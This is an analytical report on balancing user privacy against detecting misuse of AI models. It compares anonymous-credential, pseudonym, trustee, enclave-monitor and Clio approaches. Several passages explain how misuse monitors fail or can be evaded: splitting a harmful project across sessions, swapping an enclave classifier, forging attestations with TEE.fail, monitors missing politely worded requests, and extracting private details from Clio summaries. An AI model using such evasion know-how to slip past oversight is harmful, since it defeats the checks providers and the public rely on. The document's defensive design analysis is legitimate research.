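A person can change a stolen password but not their face or date of birth. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents after attacking an outside company that handled its customer support. Many of those users had sent the documents to prove their age.

Anthropic tries to reduce the risk by leaving the documents with Persona rather than copying the images to its own systems, so a thief who broke into Anthropic's servers would not find passports stored beside conversations. But using a contractor does not remove the danger, since the Discord breach happened at one. Anthropic can also view the records through Persona when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, and a court could order the companies to hand over what they hold.

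A provider could protect customers' identity documents by having the images deleted as soon as the check is complete and storing only the result, though it would then have less evidence if a customer later disputed a ban. Cryptography could protect customers further by letting them prove that they had passed a check without showing the provider who they were.

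## Anonymous credentials that can be limited or blocked

Since the 1990s, cryptographers have looked for ways to punish people without identifying them. Their main tool is the anonymous credential, which lets someone prove digitally that they meet a condition, such as having paid or not being banned, without revealing who they are. If a provider could block someone who misuses a model this way, everyone else could keep the privacy of unlinkable inference.

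Suppose someone has used a model 40 times, and the provider decides that session 40 broke its rules. With an ordinary account, the provider could ban the user before session 41, read sessions 1 to 39 and look up the user's name for the police. With plain one-time tokens it could do none of this, because it can't link the token used for session 41 to the one used for session 40. Other schemes allow some of these actions, and those that allow more generally make the user's activity more linkable.

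### Spending limits

One-time tokens are already in wide use. Mozilla (2026) lists several services that rely on Privacy Pass, a standard for such tokens, including the search engine Kagi and Private Cloud Compute, where Apple runs AI requests from its devices. The issuer limits how much someone can use a service by handing out a limited number of tokens, but the tokens carry no penalty for misuse.

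In February 2026, Crapis and Buterin proposed replacing individual tokens with one deposit that covers many requests. The user's software creates a secret number, k, and pays the deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. The contract adds a scrambled form of k to a public list. With each request, the software sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sender's secret matches one of the entries on the list without revealing the secret or which entry it matches.

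The proof also has to show that the user can pay. The software numbers its requests from zero, and the provider accepts request i only if

(i + 1) · Cmax ≤ D + R

Cmax is the most that one request can cost, D is the deposit, and R is the total of the user's refunds so far. The provider charges Cmax first and then signs a refund for the difference, because nobody knows what an answer will cost until the model has written it.

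In Crapis and Buterin's example, someone deposits 100 digital dollars and makes 500 requests, which implies a maximum price of 0.2 per request. The 500th request is number 499, counting from zero, and 500 × 0.2 = 100, so without refunds the user has to stop there. If the answers cost 0.08 on average, the user has received 60 in refunds by then. The deposit and refunds now total 160, which is enough for 800 requests at the maximum price. The extra requests bring further refunds, so the deposit eventually pays for nearly 1,250 requests.

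A dishonest user might send two different requests with the same number. To deter this, each request includes a point on a straight line:

y = k + a · x

The software calculates the slope, a, from the secret, k, and the request number, and x from the text of the request. It then calculates y = k + ax. The provider receives x and y but not k or a, and one point is not enough to work out the line. If x is 2 and y is 13, the secret could be 7 with a slope of 3, or 9 with a slope of 2. But if the user sends a different text under the same number, the provider gets a second point on the same line. If that point is (5, 22), y rose by 9 as x rose by 3, so the slope is 3 and the secret is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7.

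Anyone who knows the secret can claim the deposit. The provider can also use the secret to calculate the serial numbers of all the user's earlier requests and link them. Honest users are safe because every new request number has a new slope, so the provider never gets two points on the same line.

This rule catches people who cheat on payment, but not people who pay properly and ask for help building a weapon. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit, the policy stake. If a user makes a forbidden request, the provider can destroy this deposit but can't keep it.

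The proposal doesn't explain how the contract would find the offending user's policy stake in order to destroy it. The provider would report the serial number of the offending request, but that number cannot point to a deposit without making the user identifiable. Under the proposal as written, the provider could probably do nothing about session 41. One repair would be to require each new request to include a proof that none of the user's earlier requests is on a public list of violations, as some blocking schemes do.

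Commenters on the proposal found other flaws:

- A user could run up a bill, expose their own secret and take the deposit back before the provider collected its payment. The commenter who noticed this suggested a delay before anyone can withdraw an exposed deposit.
- The provider alone reports what each answer cost. A user who suspects it of shrinking the refunds cannot complain without giving up anonymity. Fixed prices for a few standard lengths would solve this, but might cost users 20–40% more, because they would pay for length they did not use.
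- In a second version, the user's software sent an encrypted running total of refunds with each request. The provider could not read the total but had signed it the time before, so it could recognise it. One commenter's simulation reconnected every user's requests this way, and Crapis changed the design so that the total looks different each time.

A developer has built a demonstration of most of the proposal, but left out the anonymous rate limits and penalties, which would have made it slower and more complex.

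### Blocking without a name

Blocking schemes grew out of a conflict between websites and Tor. When vandals defaced Wikipedia through Tor, its administrators could not tell which user was responsible, so they blocked everyone who connected that way. Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2011), in *Nymble*, described a way to block only the vandal. It divides the necessary knowledge between two managers:

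1. The user connects to the first manager directly, without Tor. This manager sees the user's network address and returns a pseudonym, which stays the same all day. It does not learn which website the user wants to visit.
2. The user takes the pseudonym to the second manager through Tor and names a website. The second manager issues a day's tickets for that site, for example one for every five minutes, or 288 in all.
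3. The user shows the website the ticket for the current five minutes. Tickets from different periods look unrelated.
4. If the website complains about a ticket, the second manager gives it a key for recognising the same user's tickets from then until the end of the day.

Suppose a user commits an offence in session 40 at 10 a.m. and the website complains at 3 p.m. The website can then refuse session 41 and any others that day. Everything the user did before 3 p.m. stays unlinkable, including anything between the offence and the complaint. The block ends the next day, because network addresses change hands and a longer ban might fall on a stranger. The scheme's weakness is that the two managers could together work out who was visiting which website.

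BLAC, designed by some of the same researchers, can block people without a trusted manager. Each session leaves a random-looking tag, and the website publishes a list of tags from sessions it objects to. Before a new session, the user's software proves in zero knowledge that it created none of the tags on the list. The proof has to cover every tag, so each one added increases the computation needed to start a session.

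A successor, PEREA, checks only the user's most recent sessions, such as the last ten. An offender can therefore escape by completing ten more sessions before anyone notices the offense. According to *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), websites using such schemes must either severely limit everyone's activity or repeatedly pause the service while moderators catch up.

### Proving that no penalty is outstanding

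Shih and colleagues' own scheme, zk-promises, stores a record of each user's standing on the user's device. The record might contain a reputation score, any ban, and the number of sessions the user has had that day. The provider has only a public list of sealed copies of these records, which it can't read or match to users.

In this system, each user keeps their own record. At the start of each session, the user gives the provider a random number and writes the same number in the record. If the provider later objects to the session, it posts the number and a penalty on a public noticeboard. Before starting another session, the user's software has to check the noticeboard for the numbers in the record and apply any penalties it finds.

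Few offenders would do this voluntarily, so the software must send zero-knowledge proofs that it has done so. Together they show that:

1. the record matches one of the sealed copies on the public list, without showing which
2. it is the newest version, and not a copy that the user saved before a penalty
3. the software has checked every open ticket since a certain time and applied every penalty it found
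4. after those penalties, the record still meets the provider's conditions, for example a good enough reputation and no ban

The user cannot avoid a penalty by deleting a ticket, because the record includes a fingerprint calculated from the whole list of tickets. Without a list that matches the fingerprint, the software cannot produce a valid proof. The provider can check a proof in less than four milliseconds and learns only that the statements about the record are true.

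If the provider posts a ban for session 40, the user can no longer complete the proof, so session 41 should not start. The ban may take effect late, because the provider chooses how recent the user's last check must be. With a limit of 24 hours, a user who checked just before the ban could keep using the model for up to a day. Sessions 1 to 39 remain unlinkable even after the ban.

The zk-promises scheme is still a research prototype. Its published code, *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), comes with a warning that it is full of security holes and is only for measuring performance. In *Wispy*, Shroyer used zk-promises to add anonymous posts to group chats on the messaging app Signal, but had not finished the part that registers moderators.

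### Penalties that come late

Tickets cannot stay open forever, because users would have more and more of them to check. Shih and colleagues suggest closing them after a fixed time, such as 24 hours, after which a penalty has no effect. That would suit Wikipedia, where editors make 90% of their reversals within five hours. It would work less well for AI misuse, since in Anthropic's bird flu case, for example, the researcher planned experiments with Claude over several weeks.

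A provider could instead keep tickets open for 30 days. In one of Shih and colleagues' tests on a desktop computer, each extra ticket added about a third of a second to a check. At that rate, someone with 20 sessions a day would have 600 open tickets, and a full check would take about three and a half minutes. If tickets closed after a day, it would take seven seconds. The software could run the check in the background.

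A more serious problem is that the open tickets form a list of the user's sessions. Anyone who seized the device, or obtained its contents through a court, could match the tickets to prompts the provider had stored. A longer period for catching misuse therefore exposes honest users to this risk for longer. Shih and colleagues accept that the risk may rule out such systems for extremely sensitive uses.

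Engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare are developing a simpler method, which Mozilla calls PACT. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) sets out the underlying design. Each user holds a credential with a hidden score. When the user presents the credential, the website can check whether the score is high enough and then raise or lower it, without learning the score itself. The website can block a user by accepting the credential and not returning an updated one.

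This works only while the user is connected. If the provider decides an hour later that session 40 was misuse, it will already have returned the credential and cannot tell whose score to lower. PACT should therefore work better against spam, which websites can often recognise immediately, than against misuse that takes longer to investigate.

It does have two features that could be useful to AI companies. Several websites can share one set of scores, so a user blocked by one company could not simply move to another in the group. An AI agent can also present its owner's credential, so the owner loses access if the agent misbehaves.

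### What a block leaves unknown

None of these blocking schemes lets the provider see what else the user did. When Anthropic investigated the Russian-speaking group that used Claude to rebuild its malware, it found more than 20 target organisations in the linked sessions. With zk-promises, Anthropic could have blocked the group after catching it once, but would have had much more trouble finding the other targets.

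Hidden scores can partly make up for this. Suppose a provider gives two penalty points for each session that looks slightly suspicious and bans anyone who reaches five. Someone who splits a dangerous project into three such sessions would have six points and lose access to the model, although the provider would never learn that the same person ran all three. The user's own device keeps the running total that the provider would otherwise need an account to track.

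However, a monitor that judges sessions separately still has to find something suspicious in each one. A first session that requests a textbook explanation probably deserves no points. A lower threshold would catch more people who split a project across sessions, but it would also catch virology students, who may ask slightly alarming questions every week.

### New identities

A block is effective only if the blocked user can't easily get a new credential. Tsang and colleagues tied credentials to network addresses but did not claim to have solved the problem, since a determined user can find another address. PACT would rely on things that are hard to obtain in large numbers, such as phone numbers and paid subscriptions. Crapis and Buterin would require the user to make another deposit to get a new credential.

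A person with many anonymous credentials is harder to block than a person with many accounts. After Anthropic found one person behind 29 accounts in Bangladesh, it could ban them all together. If that person had held 29 anonymous credentials instead, Anthropic would have had to catch each one separately.

Raising the price has drawbacks too, since a $500 stake would deter a student more than an intelligence service. Another approach is to give newcomers less access until they have behaved well for a while. In Shih and colleagues' example, people with a low reputation can make one edit a day, while others can make ten. This makes a new identity less useful to an offender, but honest newcomers also have to wait.

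Proof of personhood would instead limit each person to one credential. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) compares several attempts. World scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people. Idena asked its members to take tests at the same time, so that nobody could take two. The tests showed that a human was behind each account, but not who controlled it. Organisers paid members for the use of their identities, and by May 2022, 23 groups or individuals controlled at least about 40% of the accounts.

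A credential that shows only that someone has checked the user is easier to provide. Persona, which checks identities for both OpenAI and Anthropic, described an anonymous age check in July 2026. According to Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026), the company checks the user's document or selfie without learning which business requested the check, and the business learns only whether the user is old enough. This could keep children out of a chatbot without giving the provider users' identity documents, but it would not stop a banned adult from passing the check again.

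Porcelli proposes building proof of personhood on the digital identity wallets that every EU country must offer its residents by the end of 2026. An approved issuer would check the government credential in a user's wallet and sign a limited number of blind tokens, which the user could spend on any participating website. The issuer would count the tokens each wallet received without asking for a name, and could not see how they were used. A provider that flagged one session still could not refuse the same user's next session, because it would know what the user had done but not whose token it was.

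### Lasting pseudonyms

A lasting pseudonym, different at each company, would let a provider link a user's sessions without learning the user's name. The same person might be user 8301 at one AI company and user 2277 at another, and neither company could match the two numbers. Each company could continue account-level monitoring almost as before. If session 40 looked like misuse, the provider could refuse session 41, read sessions 1 to 39, and take an innocent history into account before imposing a ban.

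The user gives up unlinkability in return. If one prompt contains a name and address, the provider can connect them to everything else under that pseudonym. A pseudonym that changes every month would limit the damage to one month's sessions. But it would also let a banned user return the next month, unless the ban could carry over without linking the old pseudonym to the new one.

LLM-Tor already gives its customers both permanent and monthly pseudonyms. EU law requires the new digital wallets to be able to create a separate pseudonym for each service, which could make such pseudonyms much more common. But Porcelli points out that the current design lets someone hold several pseudonyms at one service, or delete one and create another. The EU's technical plans include a limit on this as a future requirement, but the wallets do not yet support it, so a banned user could return under a new pseudonym.

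Porcelli's scheme would also exclude everyone outside the EU and EU residents without a suitable device. A government could stop a particular person from getting new tokens by revoking their digital identity.

### Opening by trustees

The police cannot identify a user from a pseudonym alone, so some schemes let trustees reveal, or "open", a user's identity in serious cases. In 1995 the cryptographers Markus Stadler, Jean-Marc Piveteau and Jan Camenisch described fair blind signatures, which add a trustee to Chaum's method. They wanted to stop blackmailers and money launderers from exploiting anonymous electronic cash.

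With a fair blind signature, the issuer still cannot match a token to its buyer without the trustee's help. The trustee can trace the token from session 40 to the purchase it came from. It can also identify all the tokens that came from a customer's purchases, so the provider could then find sessions 1 to 39 as well.

A single trustee might be corrupt, careless or under pressure from a government, so the opening key is often split among several people. The straight line from the payment scheme shows one way to do this. If the key is 7, each of five trustees could hold a different point on the line y = 7 + 3x. Any two of them can work out the line and find the key, but one alone cannot. A curve with more unknown numbers can require three or more trustees to agree.

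*Threshold Reporting Protocol for Traceability in Anonymous Social Networks* (Blazy and Mallordy, preprint, October 2025) describes a system that allows opening, which reveals a user's identity, only after an authority has validated a certain number of abuse reports. One false accusation would therefore not be enough to expose anybody.

Requiring several reports before acting against a user suits a social network better than a chatbot. Hundreds of people may see an abusive post, and their reports are at least partly independent. Usually only the provider sees a prompt, so if it reported five sessions, the same classifier might have made the same mistake five times. Waiting for more reports could also be dangerous when one conversation describes a planned attack.

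### Who decides, and who can change the rules

In Nymble and zk-promises, the provider decides what counts as abuse and can block people for any reason. Tsang and colleagues consider this acceptable because a blocked user's earlier activity stays private. That is a good argument for a wiki, where someone banned by mistake mostly loses the chance to edit, but a weaker one for a model that people need for work. In zk-promises, the user's software can at least see which session received the penalty, so the user could in principle contest that session without revealing the others, if the provider offered an anonymous way to appeal.

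A moderator can also use bans to identify anonymous posters. Shroyer points out that if only two members of a group can post anonymously and the moderator bans one, the next anonymous post must come from the other. This is unlikely to matter on a service with millions of users, but it could on a small relay for dissidents.

Opening makes a mistaken or malicious decision more harmful, because it can reveal a person's name. The trustees might at first agree to open only cases involving weapons of mass destruction. Later, police might ask them to include child abuse, then fraud, and a government might ask them to include insulting its president. Each request could come with a court order, and the trustees could not truthfully say they were unable to help. Choosing trustees in several countries would make abuse harder but might delay them in an emergency.

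Schemes that only block people have no opening key to reveal who a user is, so a court cannot order anyone to use one. But this protection depends on the user's software. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski, in *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic*, show that a modified program could hide a user's identity inside token values that look random. Only the holder of a special key could read the identity, and an auditor with all the system's official keys would not detect it.

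They suggest that a committee could use the same trick to identify offenders without changing the Privacy Pass standard. A government could also secretly demand that the trick be used. For one type of token, they describe a separate watchdog program that destroys the hidden message by replacing the suspicious values with new random ones. Most users would have to rely on someone else to install and check this program.

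### Comparing the schemes

The table covers the case where the provider has flagged session 40 and the user has no second identity. It leaves out anything the prompts themselves reveal.

| Scheme | What the provider can do about session 41 | What it can learn about sessions 1 to 39 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass tokens | Nothing | Nothing | In use at Apple, Kagi and others |
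| Crapis and Buterin's credits | Probably nothing, unless someone repairs the policy stake | Nothing, unless the user reuses a request number | Proposal, with a partial demonstration |
| Porcelli's one-person tokens | Nothing | Nothing | Proposal that depends on the EU wallets |
| PACT | Refuse it, if the provider noticed the misuse before returning the credential | Nothing | Early drafts |
| zk-promises | Refuse it, once the user has to check for penalties again | Nothing | Research prototype |
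| Nymble | Refuse it, from the complaint until the end of the day | Nothing, if both managers are honest | Research software |
| Lasting pseudonym | Refuse it | Everything except the user's name | In use at LLM-Tor; EU wallets do not yet limit people to one per service |
| Opening by trustees | Refuse it and identify the user, if the trustees agree | Possibly everything, if the trustees agree | On paper |

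## Monitoring that keeps conversations from staff

With anonymous credentials, a provider can block a user without seeing what else they did. The opposite compromise keeps each user's sessions linked but lets only approved software examine them. The OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali defended the general idea in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. He thinks safety and privacy shouldn't be treated as a trade-off, because encryption and protected hardware can support strong safeguards without giving staff routine access to conversations. Outsiders could also check these protections instead of having to trust a written policy.

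Providers have two main ways of doing this: confidential computing, and summarising tools such as Anthropic's Clio.

### How confidential computing works

A language model needs readable text to work on. Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) considers these methods too immature for AI models. The white paper, which Anthropic wrote with a security company now called Irregular, instead describes how to decrypt a prompt inside a sealed part of a computer, known as an enclave:

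1. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and switches off the tools that programmers normally use to inspect a running program. Even the machine's own operating system cannot read what is inside.
2. The hardware measures the program in the enclave by calculating a fingerprint of its code. Changing one line of the code would change the fingerprint.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and a new encryption key belonging to the enclave. This step is called remote attestation.
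4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs. If it finds a match, it encrypts the prompt so that only this enclave can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the reply.

AI models run mostly on separate chips, so the protection has to cover those chips too. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré measured how much this slows models on an Nvidia H100. Protection reduced queries per second by 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters, but by only 0.3% for one with 32 billion. Checking the hardware added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. The test did not cover the strongest models, which are much larger and run on many chips at once.

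A fingerprint cannot show that a program is harmless, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone whose data is at stake to be able to read the source code. They also recommend a build process that anyone can repeat, so outsiders can confirm that the published code produces the approved fingerprint.

### Adding a monitor

The white paper's enclave may use prompts only for what inference strictly requires, and the design includes no misuse monitor. A provider could add one by running a classifier on each prompt and response inside the same enclave.

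A stateful monitor would also need a history that remains after the session ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic solve a similar problem for the model by storing it encrypted outside the enclave. A separate service releases the key only to an enclave with the right fingerprint. A provider could protect users' histories the same way, keeping one encrypted file per account that only the approved monitor could open. If someone split a dangerous project into three innocent-looking sessions, the monitor could open the file during the third and judge all three together.

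What the provider learned would depend on what the enclave let out:

- **A flag**, such as "weapons, severe" next to an account number. The provider could ban the account but could not check whether the monitor was right.
- **A count** of the account's suspicious sessions. This would help separate a single odd question from a pattern, but it would not explain the pattern.
- **The full conversations**, once the account had passed a threshold. Staff could then investigate much as they do now, while the conversations of everyone below the threshold stayed unread.

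Even a yes-or-no flag can be very revealing. If the monitor checked only whether a user had asked about abortion, the flag would disclose that.

Requiring several flags before the enclave releases any text protects innocent users from occasional mistakes. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, and someone has 300 conversations a month. If the enclave released text after one flag, about 26% of such users would have text released each month. If it required three flags, about one in 280 would. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, which they would not be for a novelist who writes about terrorism.

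### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. In 2025, Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute. All three run AI requests from people's phones on protected hardware. Apple publishes its server software for researchers to inspect, and iPhones send requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

These systems aim to hide identity, linkage and content together. They discard the prompt after answering it and use relays and anonymous tokens to hide who sent it. The companies can limit how many requests a device makes and train the model to refuse harmful ones, but they have little data to investigate afterwards. According to sysdesign-wiki, a reference site for engineers, abuse detection in designs like Meta's has to rely on metadata and on watching the machines from outside the enclave.

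That may be acceptable for summarising WhatsApp messages, one of the first uses Meta planned, but it would be a much larger risk for models that can break into company networks.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep a history. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, OpenAI began introducing its system, Private Safety Processing, to API customers on 22 September 2026. When a classifier flags an exchange, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the text and saves it for 30 days in cloud storage that the customer controls. OpenAI keeps an index of these records and sees only the category and severity of an alert.

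Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says automated systems will analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen login details. Alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. An industry group that includes Wells Fargo and other large US banks helped with the design.

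| Arrangement | Where the stored text is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's cloud storage | The customer |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's systems, encrypted | No human reviewer, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's systems, if a classifier flags it | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud storage, if the customer chooses | The customer |
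| Anthropic, default for its strongest models | Anthropic's systems | A small group of approved reviewers, after a flag |

OpenAI's selective storage may leave a gap when someone splits a project across sessions. If the system saves only flagged and sampled exchanges, it will probably not save an early request for a textbook explanation, so a later check would be missing the first part of the project. A window that covered all traffic would avoid this, but the customer would have to store much more.

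Neither announcement mentions enclaves or attestation. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that the companies' software must still unlock and read the text, even if their employees cannot. When that article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or explained in detail how its system would work. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, but customers cannot use a description alone to check what is running.

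The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that neither OpenAI's system nor zero data retention covers ChatGPT's consumer plans.

That could change. OpenAI has advertised for a researcher to work on secure enclaves and on "auditable private identification of high-risk content". The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services like Apple's by mid-2027. The smaller developer Cohere already offers one to businesses, and its *Security Model* says the service protects prompts even from the operator of the underlying machines.

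### Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how the tool turns conversations into patterns that staff can browse:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model gives each remaining group a title and a short description, again without private details.
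4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
5. Staff browse what is left on a map, from broad subjects such as writing help down to narrow ones such as writing a dark comedy.

The second step depends on linking chats to accounts. If Clio could not tell accounts apart, hundreds of similar chats from one person would look like chats from many people, and the group's description would describe that one person.

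Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they already knew, and it put 94% in the right category. They also ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to run Clio often.

### Using Clio to find misuse

Clio can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.

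Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, as well as Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

However, when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. The results can be linked to individual accounts, and a small number of authorised staff may then read flagged conversations. Clio therefore reduces how much staff need to read, but they can still read some conversations. Anthropic does not ban anyone on the basis of Clio's groups alone.

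Clio is also not useful for spotting a single example of extreme misuse, according to Tamkin and colleagues, because it finds patterns across many conversations. The conversations of a lone scientist planning a dangerous experiment might never fit into a group.

### Getting private details out of Clio

Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026, it announced a pilot that lets outside researchers use the system to study how people use Claude. Anthropic also published some of the group descriptions.

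In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether such descriptions could expose someone. They ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real conversations from a public dataset. Their attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add chats to the collection. The attacker learned the patient's illness from the descriptions in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. Fewer patients were vulnerable when the collection was larger. The model that checks descriptions for private information did not flag major leaks.

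Anthropic told Annamalai and colleagues that it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access. During the pilot, outside testers hired to audit the system could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outsider who plants conversations and then reads the published results.

The attack would be harder against the real Claude, because an attacker might have to add a very large number of chats. But people who misuse Claude already run thousands of accounts at once, so Anthropic should not rely on that difficulty alone. Some competing systems mathematically limit how much one conversation can affect the results, which protects privacy more reliably than asking a model to leave out private details.

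### Breaking into an enclave

Enclaves have to keep out people who may own the building, the machines and the network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several possible attacks, including physical access to the memory, side channels that reveal data indirectly, and theft of the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with a stolen key could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave.

In October 2025, academic researchers showed that this was practical with an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. This let them extract signing keys from Intel's protected hardware and use the keys to forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, and chipmakers generally do not promise protection against someone who has it.

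A curious employee would struggle to attach such a device unnoticed in a well-run data centre, but the provider could do it much more easily, whether by its own decision or under a secret government order. Enclaves therefore protect better against careless or dishonest staff than against the provider itself.

Apple hides who sent each request, which makes it harder to target a particular person because an attacker who controls one server cannot steer that person's requests to it. A monitor that keeps a history for each user would weaken this defence, because the system would have to link each request to its sender's history.

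### Who approves the monitor

Publishing the enclave's code may reveal little about what the monitor flags. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the code is a general-purpose loader that can run many models, whose parameters stay secret. If a classifier were loaded the same way, a provider could replace one that flags weapons with one that flags political dissent without changing the enclave's fingerprint.

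The provider could prevent secret replacement of the classifier by including it in the fingerprint and recording every version in a public log. Users would then know that the classifier had changed, but not what the new version flagged. Publishing the classifier would show them, but it would also let criminals practise against it until they learned how to evade it. It would be better for outside auditors to test each version privately and sign the ones they approve.

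Frequent updates would make this difficult. Attackers change their methods, so a provider may want to release a new classifier the same day, before auditors can examine it. The provider could reduce the risk by limiting the enclave's output to set fields, such as a category and a severity, and requiring a slower review to change that limit. A bad update could then still flag the wrong people, but it could not easily leak their conversations.

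If auditors find a flaw in an approved program, the key service has to stop trusting that program's fingerprint immediately. Otherwise an attacker could run the old, flawed version to open users' histories.

### Appeals and investigations

When OpenAI's system flags a business customer, the customer can examine its own records and decide whether to send any to OpenAI as part of an appeal. This works well if an employee has set off a false alarm or a thief is using the company's key. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer but does not remove it.

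Sending misuse alerts to the customer works badly if the customer is the offender. The studio whose dating apps used Claude to play thousands of invented people would have received the alerts about its own fraud. OpenAI and Anthropic both reduce this risk by choosing which customers are eligible, but neither could offer the same terms to everyone who signs up with a credit card.

Users could keep a copy of their chats and choose what to disclose in an appeal. An enclave could confirm that the copy was genuine, so that users could not remove the incriminating parts. Innocent users would still have to give up their privacy to clear their names.

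A category and severity would rarely be enough to decide whether to call the police. OpenAI's staff investigated the Tumbler Ridge account and still judged that it did not show an imminent and credible threat. A label such as "violence, severe" would have given them even less information. A system meant to prevent such attacks would need some way to release both the conversation and the user's identity.

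### Apple's plan to scan photographs

Apple proposed a similar compromise in August 2021. iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would compare a fingerprint of each photograph with a list from child-safety organisations and attach an encrypted result to the upload.

Apple could open the results only after an account had about 30 matches, because each match supplied one share of a key split like the trustees' opening key. An employee would then check reduced-quality copies of the matching images before Apple reported anyone. Apple estimated that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year.

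Security researchers and civil-liberties groups objected that governments could demand additions to the list, such as images popular with protesters. Within weeks, programmers produced different images that had the same fingerprint. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later argued that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Child abuse survivors sued Apple in 2024 for dropping the plan.

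A misuse monitor for AI would be harder to keep within limits than Apple's scanner. Apple would have compared photographs with a fixed list, and it intended to use only entries supplied by organisations in at least two countries. A classifier has to judge new text, so nobody can list in advance everything it will flag. Apple's threshold of 30 matches would also be too high for AI misuse, because a single conversation might give someone the help they need to build a weapon.

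### Automatic surveillance

Critics of Apple's plan thought it mattered little that software would do most of the looking. The same objection applies to AI monitors. Someone who loses an account or gets a police visit has suffered the consequences of surveillance, even if no employee read their other conversations. People may also censor themselves without imagining a human reader. The Wikipedia users in Penney's study probably did not expect an official to look at their visits personally, but they still avoided articles about terrorism.

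Defenders can reply that the system should be compared with what it would replace. Apple would have added a search to people's own phones, whereas AI providers already scan prompts and can let staff read them. Moving the monitor into an enclave would remove most of the human access to an ordinary ChatGPT user's conversations, though the scanning would continue. But the same system would give people who now use an unlinkable service a history that doesn't exist today.

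## Whether misuse can be detected without linked accounts

Monitoring users' histories requires linking each user's sessions, even if no employee ever reads them. An unlinkable service prevents this, so a provider that accepts its traffic has to detect misuse from the requests themselves. The main factual dispute between the two sides is how much misuse the provider would miss.

People can split a harmful task into many requests that each look harmless. Defenders have tried to group such requests by account and by subject. Only grouping by subject is possible when users are unlinkable.

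### How much one request reveals

Activity can be harmful for several reasons, and a single request reveals some of them much better than others:

| Why the activity is harmful | Example | What one request shows |
|---|---|---|
| Its content | Asking for working malware | Nearly everything |
| Who is asking, and why | A grant application for work on a dangerous virus | The subject, but not the purpose |
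| Its scale | Thousands of invented people on dating apps | One ordinary-looking conversation |
| Its parts add up | Buying goods for an arms maker despite trade controls | One ordinary-looking piece |

Anthropic gives an example of harm that comes from scale. A single request for Claude to click a button on a website looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm that cheats advertisers.

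Developers of the strongest models now routinely run separate classifiers on requests and responses, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). These classifiers work best when the content itself is harmful. In the 2026 tests by Brown and colleagues, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every hacking attempt that took place within one conversation, but it also wrongly flagged one in 20 harmless sessions. For misuse of this kind, unlinkable inference reduces a provider's ability to detect it only a little, as its advocates argue.

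Test results can make a monitor look more useful than it is. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) points out that a monitor adds protection only on requests that the model would otherwise answer. Every monitor in its tests was weakest on those requests, because both the models and the monitors treated blunt wording as a sign of harm. Combining several monitors did not help, since they missed the same kind of request. Training them on harmful and harmless requests written in the same range of styles did help, and could also help an unlinkable service.

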